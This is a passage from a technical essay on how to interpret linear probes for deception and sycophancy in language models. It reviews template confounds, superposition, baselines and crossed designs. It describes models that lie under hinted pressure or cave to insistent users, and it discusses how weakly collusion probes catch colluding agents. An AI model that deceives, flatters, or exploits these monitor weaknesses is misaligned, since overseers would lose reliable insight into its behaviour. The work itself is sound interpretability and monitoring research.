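An ally-trained probe doesn't always follow the prescribed answer. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, the probe still ranked the truth correctly, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. Good performance on ally trials doesn't show whether a probe follows the prescribed answer. For one prompt given to Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared a probe trained on that prompt with one trained on another prompt. Both were perfect on held-out ally trials, but their AUROCs on rival trials were 0.080 and 0.986. If their scores were related only through the true bit, they would correlate at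 about −0.6 on rival trials, even though both are truth probes.

### Choosing better training examples

The simplest remedy is to give the positive and negative examples the same format, so that format cancels out of the mean difference. Prompts with the same layout can still contain different instructions, so the instructions need matching too. Mohsin and Rahman gave the refusers the same brief as the colluders, but the note about refusing introduced a new difference.

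Using a different template for each probe also helps. If the common part of length 1.5 in the first example becomes two perpendicular parts of the same length, one for each probe, the cosine falls from 0.69 to zero. But if both templates still contain an instruction to misbehave, the two parts may have a cosine of, say, 0.5, which would give the probes a cosine of 0.35. Rewording an instruction is therefore not enough. Mohsin and Rahman wrote five versions of each brief and always tested a probe on a version left out of its training, but the probe still responded mainly to the brief. Bajwa and Poesio's two training sets differ more, since the deception set contrasts system prompts and the sycophancy set contrasts replies.

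A stronger remedy is to use different behaviours that the model chooses for itself under the same prompt. In one test, *Telling FIBS* kept only questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint towards a different answer and sampled up to 16 replies to each prompt. This gave both honest and deceptive replies for 197 to 601 questions per model. A probe trained on pairs of these replies couldn't separate them by the prompt alone, because both replies in a pair have the same prompt.

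Mohsin and Rahman did something similar by letting agents decide whether to follow the brief. A probe trained on these choices separated joiners from refusers in new scenarios with an AUROC of 0.98. On the earlier colluders and refusers without the brief, it scored 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the probe trained on instructed agents. But even the best version caught only 45% of collusion attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Its worst false alarms were for agents who coordinated honestly, apparently because it was partly detecting private agreement.

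Spontaneous examples can still have overlapping labels. A model that abandons its own answer for the hinted one is being deceptive and also giving in to pressure, which is close to sycophancy. A deception probe trained on such replies could therefore correlate strongly with a sycophancy probe even if neither had learned anything about a template. Jayabahu's remedy of adding examples on which the labels disagree applies here too. The training data would need to include lies that don't please the user, and agreement with the user when the user is right.

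## Geometry that reflects associations in language

Better examples for training the probes won't always separate deception from sycophancy, because a network trained on text in which flattery and lying appear together may give the two concepts overlapping directions. The overlap would then reflect a real association in language, but it might not help predict whether the model lies when it flatters.

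### How co-occurrence can shape directions

A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. This is called superposition, and it causes interference, in which one feature leaks into the readout of another. The older account, which goes back to toy models that Elhage and others published in 2022, assumes that features are rare and unrelated. Interference is then just noise, so the network keeps the directions as close to perpendicular as it can and uses a nonlinearity to suppress what leaks through. On that account, directions for flattery and lying should be nearly perpendicular.

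In March 2026, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, argued that interference can help when features occur together. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the", and recorded which of them appeared in each stretch of 20 lines or paragraphs. This gives a list of 10,000 ones and zeros, or "bag of words", that ignores word order. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and tries to reconstruct it. If x_i is 1 when word i is present and w_i is that word's direction, the reconstruction is

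$$\hat x_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(|w_i|^2x_i+\sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j+b_i\Big)$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero and b_i is an offset. The sum in the middle is the interference from other words.

Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appeared together and the network had only one dimension for both. If each word has a weight of 0.71 on that dimension, then each word's squared length is 0.5, and so is the dot product between the two words. When both words are present, each has a reconstruction of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is the correct value, and half of it comes from the other word. Perpendicular directions would need two dimensions and twice the total squared weight.

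If a text contains "December" but not "Christmas", this network wrongly outputs 0.5 for both words. A negative offset can suppress the false output for "Christmas", but it also weakens the correct reconstructions. Because both words share a single dimension, the scores of a "December" probe and a "Christmas" probe correlate at 1 on any set of texts, even if only one of the words ever appears in them.

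The trained networks worked partly in this way. "Christmas" on its own was reconstructed at only about 0.2, and the surrounding words improved this in 81% of the validation samples that contained "Christmas". The months formed a circle, because January appears more often with December and February than with August. With 200 dimensions, the word directions clustered clearly by topic, such as sport. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but came back when training penalised large weights. Prieto and colleagues explain this by the total squared weight each arrangement needs, which is about one unit per word for nearly separate directions but only one per dimension for the shared arrangement.

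How much feature directions overlap depends on how tightly a network has to compress the features. In a synthetic version with 12 features, the directions became perpendicular once the network had 12 dimensions, though the features were just as correlated. Both arrangements can coexist in one network. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout recovered the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while 4,073 others needed the nonlinearity.

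Words that the network reconstructed badly, with an R² below 0.3, still fell into sensible clusters. The network had placed them near related words without storing much about each one. A probe for a rare concept could likewise have a plausible-looking direction that mostly reflects the concept's more common neighbours.

### When features that occur together move apart

Several of the same researchers had reported the opposite pattern in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), first released in October 2025. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained small networks on a different task. The input contained evidence for several classes, and the network had to compress it into fewer dimensions than there were classes and then pick the class with the most evidence. When evidence for two classes tended to appear together, the directions for those classes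 became perpendicular. The other angles varied between training runs.

The difference in tasks probably explains much of this. If two classes often have evidence at the same time and share a direction, the network can't determine which has more. If their directions are opposite, the evidence cancels and a third class may win. Perpendicular directions avoid both errors. The bag-of-words task doesn't require a choice between "December" and "Christmas", so each word can help to reconstruct the other. Words in real text also vary together in large groups that a few dimensions can summarise, whereas isolated pairs leave little to compress except the distinction within each pair.

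Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers, in which similar classes such as cats and dogs ended up close together. Each training image had only one label, so the labels never occurred together. The overlap must have come from shared appearance, so related directions do not always reflect co-occurrence.

Training a language model plausibly rewards both shared directions, which help it guess the topic of a passage, and separate directions, which help it choose between two close alternatives. Prieto and colleagues found clusters and months arranged in a circle in a small two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to list the words it had seen so far, which is also a reconstruction task. Neither toy model can show how far the representations of flattery and lying overlap in a chat model.

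### Semantic scales in token embeddings

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) makes the most detailed comparison with human associations. It builds on a finding from the 1950s that when people rate words on dozens of scales, such as kind–cruel or soft–hard, three underlying dimensions account for most of the pattern in their ratings: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (lively or still).

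Kozlowski and colleagues used a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. They dropped words that the models split into several tokens, as well as redundant or unreliable scales. This left 301 words on 28 scales, and about 24 people rated each word on each scale. From the models, they used token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent each token before the first layer. To get a direction for kind–cruel, they took the difference between the embeddings in each of ten antonym pairs, rescaled each difference to length 1, and averaged the ten. A word's score was the cosine between its embedding and this direction. The main results are for three Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Llama and Qwen models gave similar but somewhat weaker results.

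The scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Three components explained 40–55% of the variance in the 28 scores. If the scores were uncorrelated, three components would explain 11%, or about 17% for the top three once chance correlations in a sample of only 301 words are included. The first component was evaluation and the third was roughly activity, but the second was closer to vibrancy (plain against spicy) than to potency.

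Anisotropy could also produce few components, but it wouldn't explain why the same scales correlate in the model and in people. In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, the correlations between scales matched those in the survey at 0.82 for the 301 words and 0.73 for the whole vocabulary. The cosines between the scale directions, which don't depend on which words are scored, matched the survey correlations at 0.76. Many of these cosines were below 0.05, and many others were between 0.1 and 0.3. This is good evidence that much of the shared geometry reflects the content of the scales.

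Kozlowski and colleagues also tried whitening, which rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in every direction. The average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20%. They conclude that the overlap between directions faithfully reflects meaning rather than noise. That is reasonable for the agreement that whitening removed, but most of the agreement survived and so didn't depend on the uneven variance. Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. People who like something tend to rate it favourably on every scale, and a model that reproduces this tendency matches the ratings better without describing the world more accurately.

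In the last experiment, they changed a word's embedding and asked the model about the word. For example, they moved "winter" towards beautiful by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked whether the model associated winter more with "kind" or "cruel". They averaged the answers over ten antonym pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. Moving "winter" towards beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across pairs of scales, these off-target effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. In the smallest model, the effects averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs. They were smaller but still clear in the larger models.

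Some of this proportionality follows from the geometry of the edit. If the embedding of "winter" is initially perpendicular to both the beauty and kindness directions, the edit gives it a cosine of 0.33 with the beauty direction. If the kindness direction has a cosine of 0.3 with beauty, the same edit gives "winter" a cosine of about 0.10 with kindness. The experiment also shows that this small change carries through all the layers to the model's answer.

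These results concern the embedding matrix, not the deep activations that deception probes use. A token has the same embedding in every context, while deception is a property of a whole exchange. The associations may persist in later layers, but those layers could also separate concepts that the embeddings blend.

### Probes that overstate a real association

Geometry can reflect a real association but exaggerate its strength. In *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues tested this with facts whose true correlations are easy to compute. They trained linear probes on the deep activations of four Llama and Qwen models to predict attributes such as a person's birth year or a city's population. They tested each probe on the other attributes of 402 people and 777 places.

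The correlations between attributes in the probes' predictions broadly followed those in the real data, but some were implausibly strong. A probe trained on career start years predicted people's birth years better than a probe trained on birth years did.

Takagi and colleagues used partial correlations to separate birth year from career start. In Llama 3.1 8B, the career-start probe's predictions had a partial correlation above 0.4 with birth year after controlling for career start, but below 0.2 with career start after controlling for birth year. So the probe mostly tracked birth year. The birth-year probe was much less affected by career start. Takagi and colleagues suggest that models store well-known attributes more firmly and that lesser-known ones get mixed up with them.

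The same could happen with behaviours. If text mentions lying far more often than sycophancy, a sycophancy probe might partly detect lying. Its scores would then correlate with a deception probe's scores more strongly than the two behaviours correlate in the text. This could happen even without a faulty training template.

### Personality and emotion directions

Directions for personality traits come from deep activations and are closer to the running example. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built ten such directions in *PERSONA*, one for each end of each "Big Five" personality dimension. For each trait, they had a model answer questions under system prompts that encouraged or suppressed the trait, then took the difference between the mean activations under the two kinds of prompt. They describe the directions as approximately orthogonal, but some of the cosines between them are large. The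 table compares four of these cosines with how strongly the unmodified model showed each trait, as rated from 0 to 100 by another language model.

| Pair of traits | Direction cosine | Default trait scores |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | 0.75 | 96 and 94 |
| Outgoing and careless | 0.64 | 45 and 3 |
| Nervous and careless | 0.60 | 13 and 3 |
| Calm and careless | −0.71 | 96 and 3 |

Feng and colleagues attribute these cosines to stereotypes in the training text, such as the idea that calm people are reliable. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often the traits occur together in text. Another possible explanation is that the model's default scores are already close to the maximum for calm and dependable, so encouraging either trait changes little. Both directions may therefore mostly reflect the difference between a normal assistant and one prompted to misbehave. For careless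 and nervous, the encouraging prompt is the one that moves the model away from its default. This would explain the signs of three of the four cosines, but not obviously the sign for outgoing and careless.

Research on how models represent characters supports this explanation. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 240 traits in each of three larger models. The main component had traits such as conscientious, methodical and calm at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. The paper interprets this component as a measure of how closely the model resembles its default assistant persona. Two trait probes could therefore correlate because both traits are typical of an assistant.

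The stereotype and assistant explanations are compatible if the assistant persona comes from text. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis for 275 character roles in a base model, which had no chat training, and found main components nearly identical to those of the chat version. They suggest that the components come from the pre-training text. But the base model was processing replies that the chat model had written, so some of the similarity may come from both models processing the same replies.

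Such a structure can recur across many models, as it does for emotion directions. In *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) ran twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on short passages describing 21 emotional states, including neutral. For each model, Jeong averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the overall mean, and computed the cosines between all 210 pairs of emotions. In five of the six model families, the chat models' cosines ranked the pairs similarly, with rank correlations of 0.74 to 0.92.

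An arrangement that recurs in separately trained models is unlikely to be an accident of one model's geometry. Jeong offers three explanations that the data can't distinguish: the training objective tends to produce this arrangement, the models' training texts overlap, or human language organises emotions this way. A simpler possibility is that the passages for "afraid" and "anxious" share vocabulary. All the models were given the same passages, so every model would then place the two emotions close together.

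The agreement also depends heavily on method. Jeong reports several confounds:

- **Extraction method.** Directions from passages that a model read and from stories that it wrote gave sets of cosines that correlated at only 0.09 in Mistral 7B and 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B.
- **Implementation details.** Changing eight settings of the story-writing method, such as the layer and the number of samples, reduced the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03.
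- **Numerical precision.** Storing the weights in 8 bits instead of 16 gave correlations of 0.22 in Mistral and 0.53 in Llama.
- **Anisotropy.** The base version of Gemma 3 1B, whose activations had an average cosine of 0.997, correlated at only about 0.2 with every other model.

These differences are large enough to make the phrase "the emotion geometry of a model" misleading. The five families share a geometry under one procedure, but another reasonable procedure can give the same model a very different one.

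### Text, representation and behaviour

Someone who finds overlapping directions for flattery and lying could be making any of three claims. The first is that the two are associated in text, which co-occurrence counts or reader surveys can test. The second is that the model represents them as associated. Testing this requires activations and some assurance that the overlap isn't due to training templates or the choice of inputs. The third is that the model lies more when it flatters, which only ratings of its behaviour can establish.

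Kozlowski and colleagues have good evidence for the claims about human associations and representation, at least for single words. Their steering experiment also shows that the overlap affects the model's answers, but those answers are judgements about words. A model that associates beauty with kindness will call a beautiful winter kind, but this doesn't make the model itself kinder when it writes beautifully.

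A model needs to represent associations between behaviours even when it doesn't engage in them. Suppose a user asks for a summary of *King Lear*, in which two daughters flatter and deceive their father. An accurate summary describes both flattery and deceit, so a sycophancy probe and a deception probe might both score it highly. If half the conversations in a dataset were about such plots and half were about gardening, the two probes' scores could correlate strongly even if the model never flattered or deceived anyone.

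Jeong also found very different behaviour in two models with similar emotion representations, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. Their emotion cosines correlated at 0.81, about average for the five families. When a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer, Qwen abandoned its correct one in 80% of cases and Llama in 20%. Jeong concludes that such differences arise later in the models' processing, not in the shared emotion representation. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from one pair of models and ten scenarios, and there was little reason to expect the arrangement of emotions to predict stubbornness. Still, the comparison shows that models can arrange related concepts similarly and differ fourfold in sycophantic behaviour.

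Within a single model, a large cosine between two trait directions can overstate how much steering towards one trait changes the other. In Feng and colleagues' data, the nervous and careless directions have a cosine of 0.60, but steering towards nervousness raised the carelessness score only 18% as much as it raised the nervousness score.

Deception and sycophancy are plausibly associated in text, but Ying and colleagues' truth probes performed poorly on sycophantic lies, which is hard to reconcile with a large overlap in representation. Hunter and colleagues found separate factors for sycophancy and honesty-humility, which is mild evidence against a link between sycophantic and deceptive behaviour. A correlation of 0.6 between the deception and sycophancy probes could therefore accurately reflect how people write about flatterers, even if the model's own flattery and lying are largely unrelated.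 Further training could still link the two behaviours. If it made the model more sycophantic by shifting its activations along a direction shared with lying, the model might also lie more often, which could be tested by counting its lies before and after the training.

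## Baselines and crossed designs

A correlation of 0.6 between the deception and sycophancy scores is hard to interpret without knowing how strongly two unrelated probes would correlate. That baseline can be surprisingly high. Even if the correlation is well above it, the two behaviours may tend to occur together, the conversations may differ in other ways that affect both scores, or one probe may respond to both behaviours. Comparing conversations that contain both behaviours, only deception, only sycophancy, or neither can separate these explanations.

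### Two random directions

Suppose someone draws two probe directions u and v, each of length 1, independently and at random in d dimensions. Let λ_i be the variance of the activations along the i-th principal direction. The covariance of the two scores is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i u_i v_i$$

This is zero on average, since each product u_i v_i is as likely to be negative as positive. Each squared weight averages 1/d, so the squared covariance averages Σλ_i²/d². The variance of each score averages Σλ_i/d. Dividing the average squared covariance by the square of this variance gives the typical squared correlation:

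$$r^2\approx\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}=\frac{1}{D}$$

Here D is the effective dimension, so the typical correlation is about 0.22 when D is 20 and 0.10 when D is 100. The number of coordinates cancels out, so a wider model doesn't necessarily have smaller chance correlations.

The direction cosine, by contrast, has a typical size of 1/√d for random directions, which is only 0.011 in 8,192 dimensions. A score correlation of 0.6 is 54 times that size, but less than three times the typical score correlation for random directions when the effective dimension is 20. If the activations varied equally along 20 directions and not at all along the others, about one random pair in 250 would have a correlation beyond ±0.6. With eight such directions, about one pair in 11 would.

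Guda's measurements show that the two baselines can differ widely. From Llama 8B to Llama 70B, the width doubles from 4,096 to 8,192 coordinates, which lowers the typical cosine between random directions from 0.016 to 0.011. But on varied story openings, the effective dimension of the highest-variance group rose only from 9.3 to 10.7, so random directions within that group would have a typical score correlation of about 0.3 in both models.

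The baseline also depends on the layer. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small transformers with 768 coordinates and found an effective dimension of about 10 in the middle layers and at least 70 in the last. The typical chance correlation is therefore 0.32 in the middle layers and at most 0.12 in the last.

People typically compute effective dimension from a sample covariance matrix (*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, 2025), and a small sample of conversations lowers the result. For Gaussian activations, n conversations and a true effective dimension of D, the reciprocal of the sample value is about 1/D + 1/n. So if D is 100, a sample of 100 conversations will give about 50. This bias is a problem for estimating the true dimension but not for this baseline, because the correlation between two scores also varies more by chance in a small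 sample, and the sample value accounts for that extra variation.

### What each baseline preserves

Fitted probes are not random directions, so a fair baseline should share the features of the real probes that are not being tested. For example, activations with variance 100 along each of ten directions and variance 1 along each of 4,000 others have an effective dimension of 240. For these activations, the table gives the typical correlation between two baseline probes over a large set of conversations.

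| Baseline | What it preserves | Typical score correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random directions | The activations being scored | 0.06 |
| Random directions within the top ten principal components | Also the use of high-variance directions | 0.32 |
| Difference of means, refitted on shuffled labels | The training examples and the fitting method | 0.30 |
| Linear discriminant, refitted on shuffled labels | The training examples and the fitting method | 0.02 |
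| Control task | Also the grouping of examples by word, fact or topic | Depends on the groups |
| Model with random weights | The texts, labels, architecture and fitting method | Depends on the texts |

As in the earlier example, a difference-of-means probe picks up more chance weight on high-variance directions than a linear discriminant does. Each direction contributes variance to the difference-of-means score in proportion to its squared eigenvalue, λ_i², so the effective dimension has to be recalculated with squared eigenvalues, which lowers it from 240 to 11 here. With an accurate covariance estimate, all 4,010 directions contribute equally to the variance of the discriminant's score.

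Neuroscientists have faced a similar choice of baseline. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) compared the ten main dimensions of neural activity while monkeys prepared a reach with the ten main dimensions during the movement. The two sets were nearly orthogonal, but random sets in a high-dimensional space can be too, so the researchers drew random dimensions according to the covariance of the recorded activity. The real sets overlapped less than these random ones, which is evidence that the brain keeps preparation and movement apart.

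Studies of language models often use the isotropic baseline. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors meant to make a model admit when a hint influenced its answer. For three of four kinds of hint, the vectors in Gemma-3 12B had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, against 0 ± 0.02 for random directions. These cosines are probably too large to be chance, but the margin is smaller than the random directions suggest, because two difference-of-means vectors fitted to meaningless labels have a typical cosine of one over the square root of the effective dimension, which could easily be 0.2.

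A baseline should also reproduce any overlap between the probes' training sets. Suppose two difference-of-means probes share their negative examples but have different positive examples, and all three sets are the same size and come from the same distribution. The sampling error in the negative mean then enters both probes, so their expected cosine is 0.5. Their scores also correlate at about 0.5. Shuffling each probe's labels separately would remove this overlap and make 0.5 look significant.

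### SteerCheck and the alignment that shuffling retains

Shuffled labels can also produce a baseline that is too similar to the real probe. In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this for steering. They built an anti-sycophancy direction for Qwen3-14B by averaging the difference in activations across 128 pairs of contrasting examples. They compared its effect on the model's answers with the effects of 320 directions from each of three families. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every direction so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral text by about the same amount.

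The isotropic family consisted of random directions, and the second family of random directions within the top eight principal components. For the sign-randomised family, they multiplied each pair's difference d_i by a random sign ε_i of +1 or −1 before averaging:

$$v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i d_i$$

This amounts to swapping the labels in a random half of the pairs, and it preserves the examples and the method of construction.

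| Family | Standard deviation of cosine with the real direction | Cosine of at least 0.5 | Draws with a larger effect than the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight components | 0.338 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

The real direction's average effect was significantly larger than those of the isotropic and top-eight families, with an adjusted p-value of 0.009 for each. The comparison with the sign-randomised family was not significant, with a p-value of 0.016 against a threshold of 0.01. But the four sign-randomised directions with larger effects had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with the real direction, so they were nearly the same direction. Within this family, the rank correlation between a direction's cosine with the real direction and its effect was 0.94.

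More training pairs wouldn't solve this. Random signs shrink the component along the real direction in proportion to 1/√n, but they shrink the vector's total length at the same rate. The spread of the cosines is therefore about

$$A=\frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i\cdot u)}{\mathrm{rms}(|d_i|)}$$

where u is the real direction, rescaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the extreme case where every pair has the same difference, A is 1 and every sign-randomised direction is either the real one or its exact opposite. For the direction they tested, A was 0.61. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the simulated spread of the cosines was never below 0.44.

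Luo and colleagues conclude, and it seems right, that this alignment limits what the randomisation test can distinguish but doesn't invalidate it. The test would give correct p-values if the labels were interchangeable within pairs. But when the labels matter, a sign-randomised direction isn't an unrelated direction. The isotropic baseline has the opposite weakness. Isotropic directions had on average 26% of the real direction's effect, and directions with a cosine of about 0.3 had 73%, so beating the isotropic baseline doesn't show that the effect is specific to one direction. The comparison of effects covers only one behaviour at one layer of one model.

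The same problem affects correlations between probes. Suppose the deception probe correlates at 0.6 with the real sycophancy probe, and a shuffled sycophancy probe typically correlates at ±0.58 with the real one. If the shuffled probe is related to the deception probe only through the real sycophancy probe, the two will typically correlate at about ±0.35. Someone could then dismiss a real relationship because the baseline already includes part of it. Subtracting the average difference from every d_i before randomising the signs reduces this problem, since only the variation between pairs remains. Reporting how strongly the shuffled probes correlate with the real one would also help.

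### Control tasks

A shuffled-label baseline treats every example as separate, but a probe may do well by recognising particular words or topics. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a baseline to test for this. The real task was predicting each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe could learn this only by memorising the words. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

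A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its extra 0.1 points on the real task were weak evidence that it read the representation better than the linear probe. The linear probe could also memorise a good deal, since random guessing among 45 parts of speech would score far below 71.2%.

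Later work disputed this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that fixed random labels remove all ambiguity from language and leave a trivial memorisation task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the assumption that success on a control task is due to the probe alone. Its own prompting method scored as the least selective, but its other experiments suggested the opposite. These are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity, but a control task is still useful for checking whether a correlation could come from how the examples are grouped.

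For a sycophancy probe trained on conversations about many topics, the equivalent control labels each topic at random, so all conversations on a topic share a label. Refitting the probe on many such labellings shows how strongly a probe that only detects topics would correlate with the deception probe. If the training set instead has a positive and a negative version of every conversation, the topic largely cancels out of the difference of means. The topic control would then overstate the chance correlation, so randomly swapping the labels within each pair is a better control.

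### Models with random weights

Another baseline is to train the same probes on a network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for this baseline. Its title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found responses to human emotions in a dead salmon. The paper trained sentiment probes on BERT, an early transformer, and on 100 copies with random weights. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Random networks still pass on information about which words a text contains, and those words often reveal the sentiment.

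Some results survive this test. The paper's probes for predicting the coordinates of places from their names reached an R² of about 0.45 on the token embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random transformer blocks lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

Hewitt and Liang found a case in which comparing accuracy with an untrained network would have been misleading on its own. A linear probe scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, which would suggest that training added almost nothing. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo, so the probe on ELMo seems to have relied less on recognising words.

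Applying this baseline to the deception and sycophancy probes means feeding the same conversations to a randomly initialised copy of the model, refitting both probes and correlating their new scores. The trained model has to write the replies, because the random copy can only produce gibberish. If the new correlation is 0.5, the wording of the texts is enough to produce most of the original 0.6. If it is 0.1, training matters, but the original correlation could still come from a learned high-variance direction or a learned response to the template.

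With any of these baselines, a p-value can be calculated by counting how many of B baseline correlations are at least as large as the observed one. If there are k, then

$$p=\frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

A p-value computed from B draws can't be smaller than 1/(B + 1), or about 0.01 for 100 draws. Luo and colleagues' first screen used 100 draws per family, and correcting for three comparisons raised the lowest possible p-value to about 0.03, above their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 draws per family to reach that threshold after the correction.

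### Splitting the covariance by behaviour

A correlation that beats every baseline could still have several causes. Labels for what the model did in each conversation make it possible to divide the covariance into two parts. Let Y be the combination of the two labels, such as "deceptive and not sycophantic". There are four combinations, or cells. The law of total covariance states that

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_a,s_b)=E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(s_a,s_b\mid Y)\big]+\mathrm{Cov}\big(E[s_a\mid Y],\,E[s_b\mid Y]\big)$$

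The first term is the average covariance between the two probes' scores across conversations in the same cell. The second is the covariance between the probes' mean scores across cells. Subtracting the cell mean from every score and correlating what is left gives the within-behaviour correlation.

Neuroscientists make a similar split when they record two neurons at once. *Visual information is broadcast among cortical areas in discrete channels* gives the standard definitions. The signal correlation is the correlation between the neurons' mean responses to each stimulus, and the noise correlation is the correlation that remains across trials after subtracting those means. The two don't add up to the total correlation, because each has its own denominator. *Adaptation of retinal discriminability to natural scenes* instead divides the signal and noise covariances by the same total variances,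 which makes the two parts comparable.

Two steps in these methods also apply to probes. *Correlated structure of neuronal firing in macaque visual cortex limits information* rescales the responses to each stimulus to unit variance before pooling them, so that stimuli with more variable responses don't dominate. The same step helps if scores vary more among deceptive conversations than among honest ones. *Neural populations within macaque early vestibular pathways are adapted to encode natural* pairs one neuron's response with another neuron's response from a different trial, which removes noise correlations. For probes, one would pair the deception score of one conversation with the sycophancy score of another from the same cell of the crossed design. Any remaining correlation comes from differences between cells.

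With only four cells, the signal correlation is a poor measure, and the cell means are more informative. Four means can differ along at most three directions, so the effective dimension between cells is at most 3, and two random directions would have a typical signal correlation of at least 0.58. The within-behaviour correlation needs its own baseline, based on the effective dimension within cells. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how similar different models' answers are, calculates effective dimension separately within groups, between groups and for the pooled data, and notes that the first two don't sum to the third.

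Calling the variation within a cell "noise" can also be misleading. That variation includes differences in topic, length, activation norm and anything else the labels leave out. It may even include differences in behaviour, because a yes-or-no label doesn't record degree. If bolder lies tend to come with heavier flattery, the deception and sycophancy scores will correlate even among conversations labelled as both. An experimenter also chooses a stimulus before the neurons respond, whereas a model's behaviour depends on its activations. Suppose a model gives in to a user when the sum of the user's pressure and its own uncertainty is high enough. Among the conversations in which it gives in, pressure and uncertainty will tend to be negatively correlated even if they are unrelated overall.

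### Three causes of the same correlation

Suppose that each behaviour occurs in half of the conversations and has a label of +1 when present and −1 when absent. Each probe's score is the label for its own behaviour plus noise with variance 1. The label also has variance 1, so each score has variance 2. At least three different mechanisms could then produce a correlation of 0.25:

- **Correlated noise.** The behaviours are independent, but the noise in the two scores correlates at 0.5. The covariance is 0.5, and 0.5/2 = 0.25.
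- **Coupled behaviours.** The noise is independent, but the labels correlate at 0.5. The covariance is again 0.5 and the correlation 0.25.
- **Cross-response.** The behaviours and the noise are all independent, but the sycophancy probe also responds to deception, with weight k. The covariance is k, and the variance of the sycophancy score rises to 2 + k². The correlation is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{2(2+k^2)}}$$

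which equals 0.25 when k is about 0.53.

A correlation between two probes reflects how the model acts only if it comes from coupled behaviours. It could also come from correlated noise, which activation norms or a high-variance direction could cause. Or one probe may respond to the other's concept, either because the probes share a training template or because the concepts overlap in the representation.

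Comparing average scores can't separate these mechanisms. With coupled behaviours, the mean sycophancy score is 1.00 higher in deceptive conversations than in honest ones, because more of the deceptive conversations are sycophantic. With a cross-response, the difference is nearly the same, at 1.07. A sycophancy probe that scores deceptive conversations highly may therefore be working correctly.

### Crossing the two behaviours

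A crossed design includes conversations from all four cells, ideally in equal numbers. It compares deceptive with honest conversations while holding sycophancy fixed, and sycophantic with candid ones while holding deception fixed. The table shows what each mechanism predicts.

| Measurement | Correlated noise | Coupled behaviours | Cross-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score correlation, natural conversations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
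| Label correlation, natural conversations | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Within-behaviour correlation | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of deception on the sycophancy score, with sycophancy fixed | 0 | 0 | 1.07 |
| Score correlation, equal cells | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

A crossed design with equal numbers of examples in its four cells removes any correlation between the labels, so it can't show whether the behaviours tend to occur together. Measuring that requires the frequencies of the four combinations in natural conversations. The crossed set shows how the probes respond to each combination.

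Real correlations will usually have more than one cause. Let a_D and a_S be the deception score's weights on the deception and sycophancy labels, and b_D and b_S the sycophancy score's weights on the same labels. If ρ is the correlation between the labels and c the average covariance within cells, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(s_a,s_b)=c+a_Db_D+a_Sb_S+\rho\,(a_Db_S+a_Sb_D)$$

A regression of each score on both labels estimates the four weights. The formula assumes that each behaviour occurs half the time and that the effects of the two behaviours add up. Comparing the four cell means tests whether the effects add up. If deception raises the sycophancy score by 2 in sycophantic conversations but by 0 in candid ones, the average effect of 1 is wrong for both kinds of conversation.

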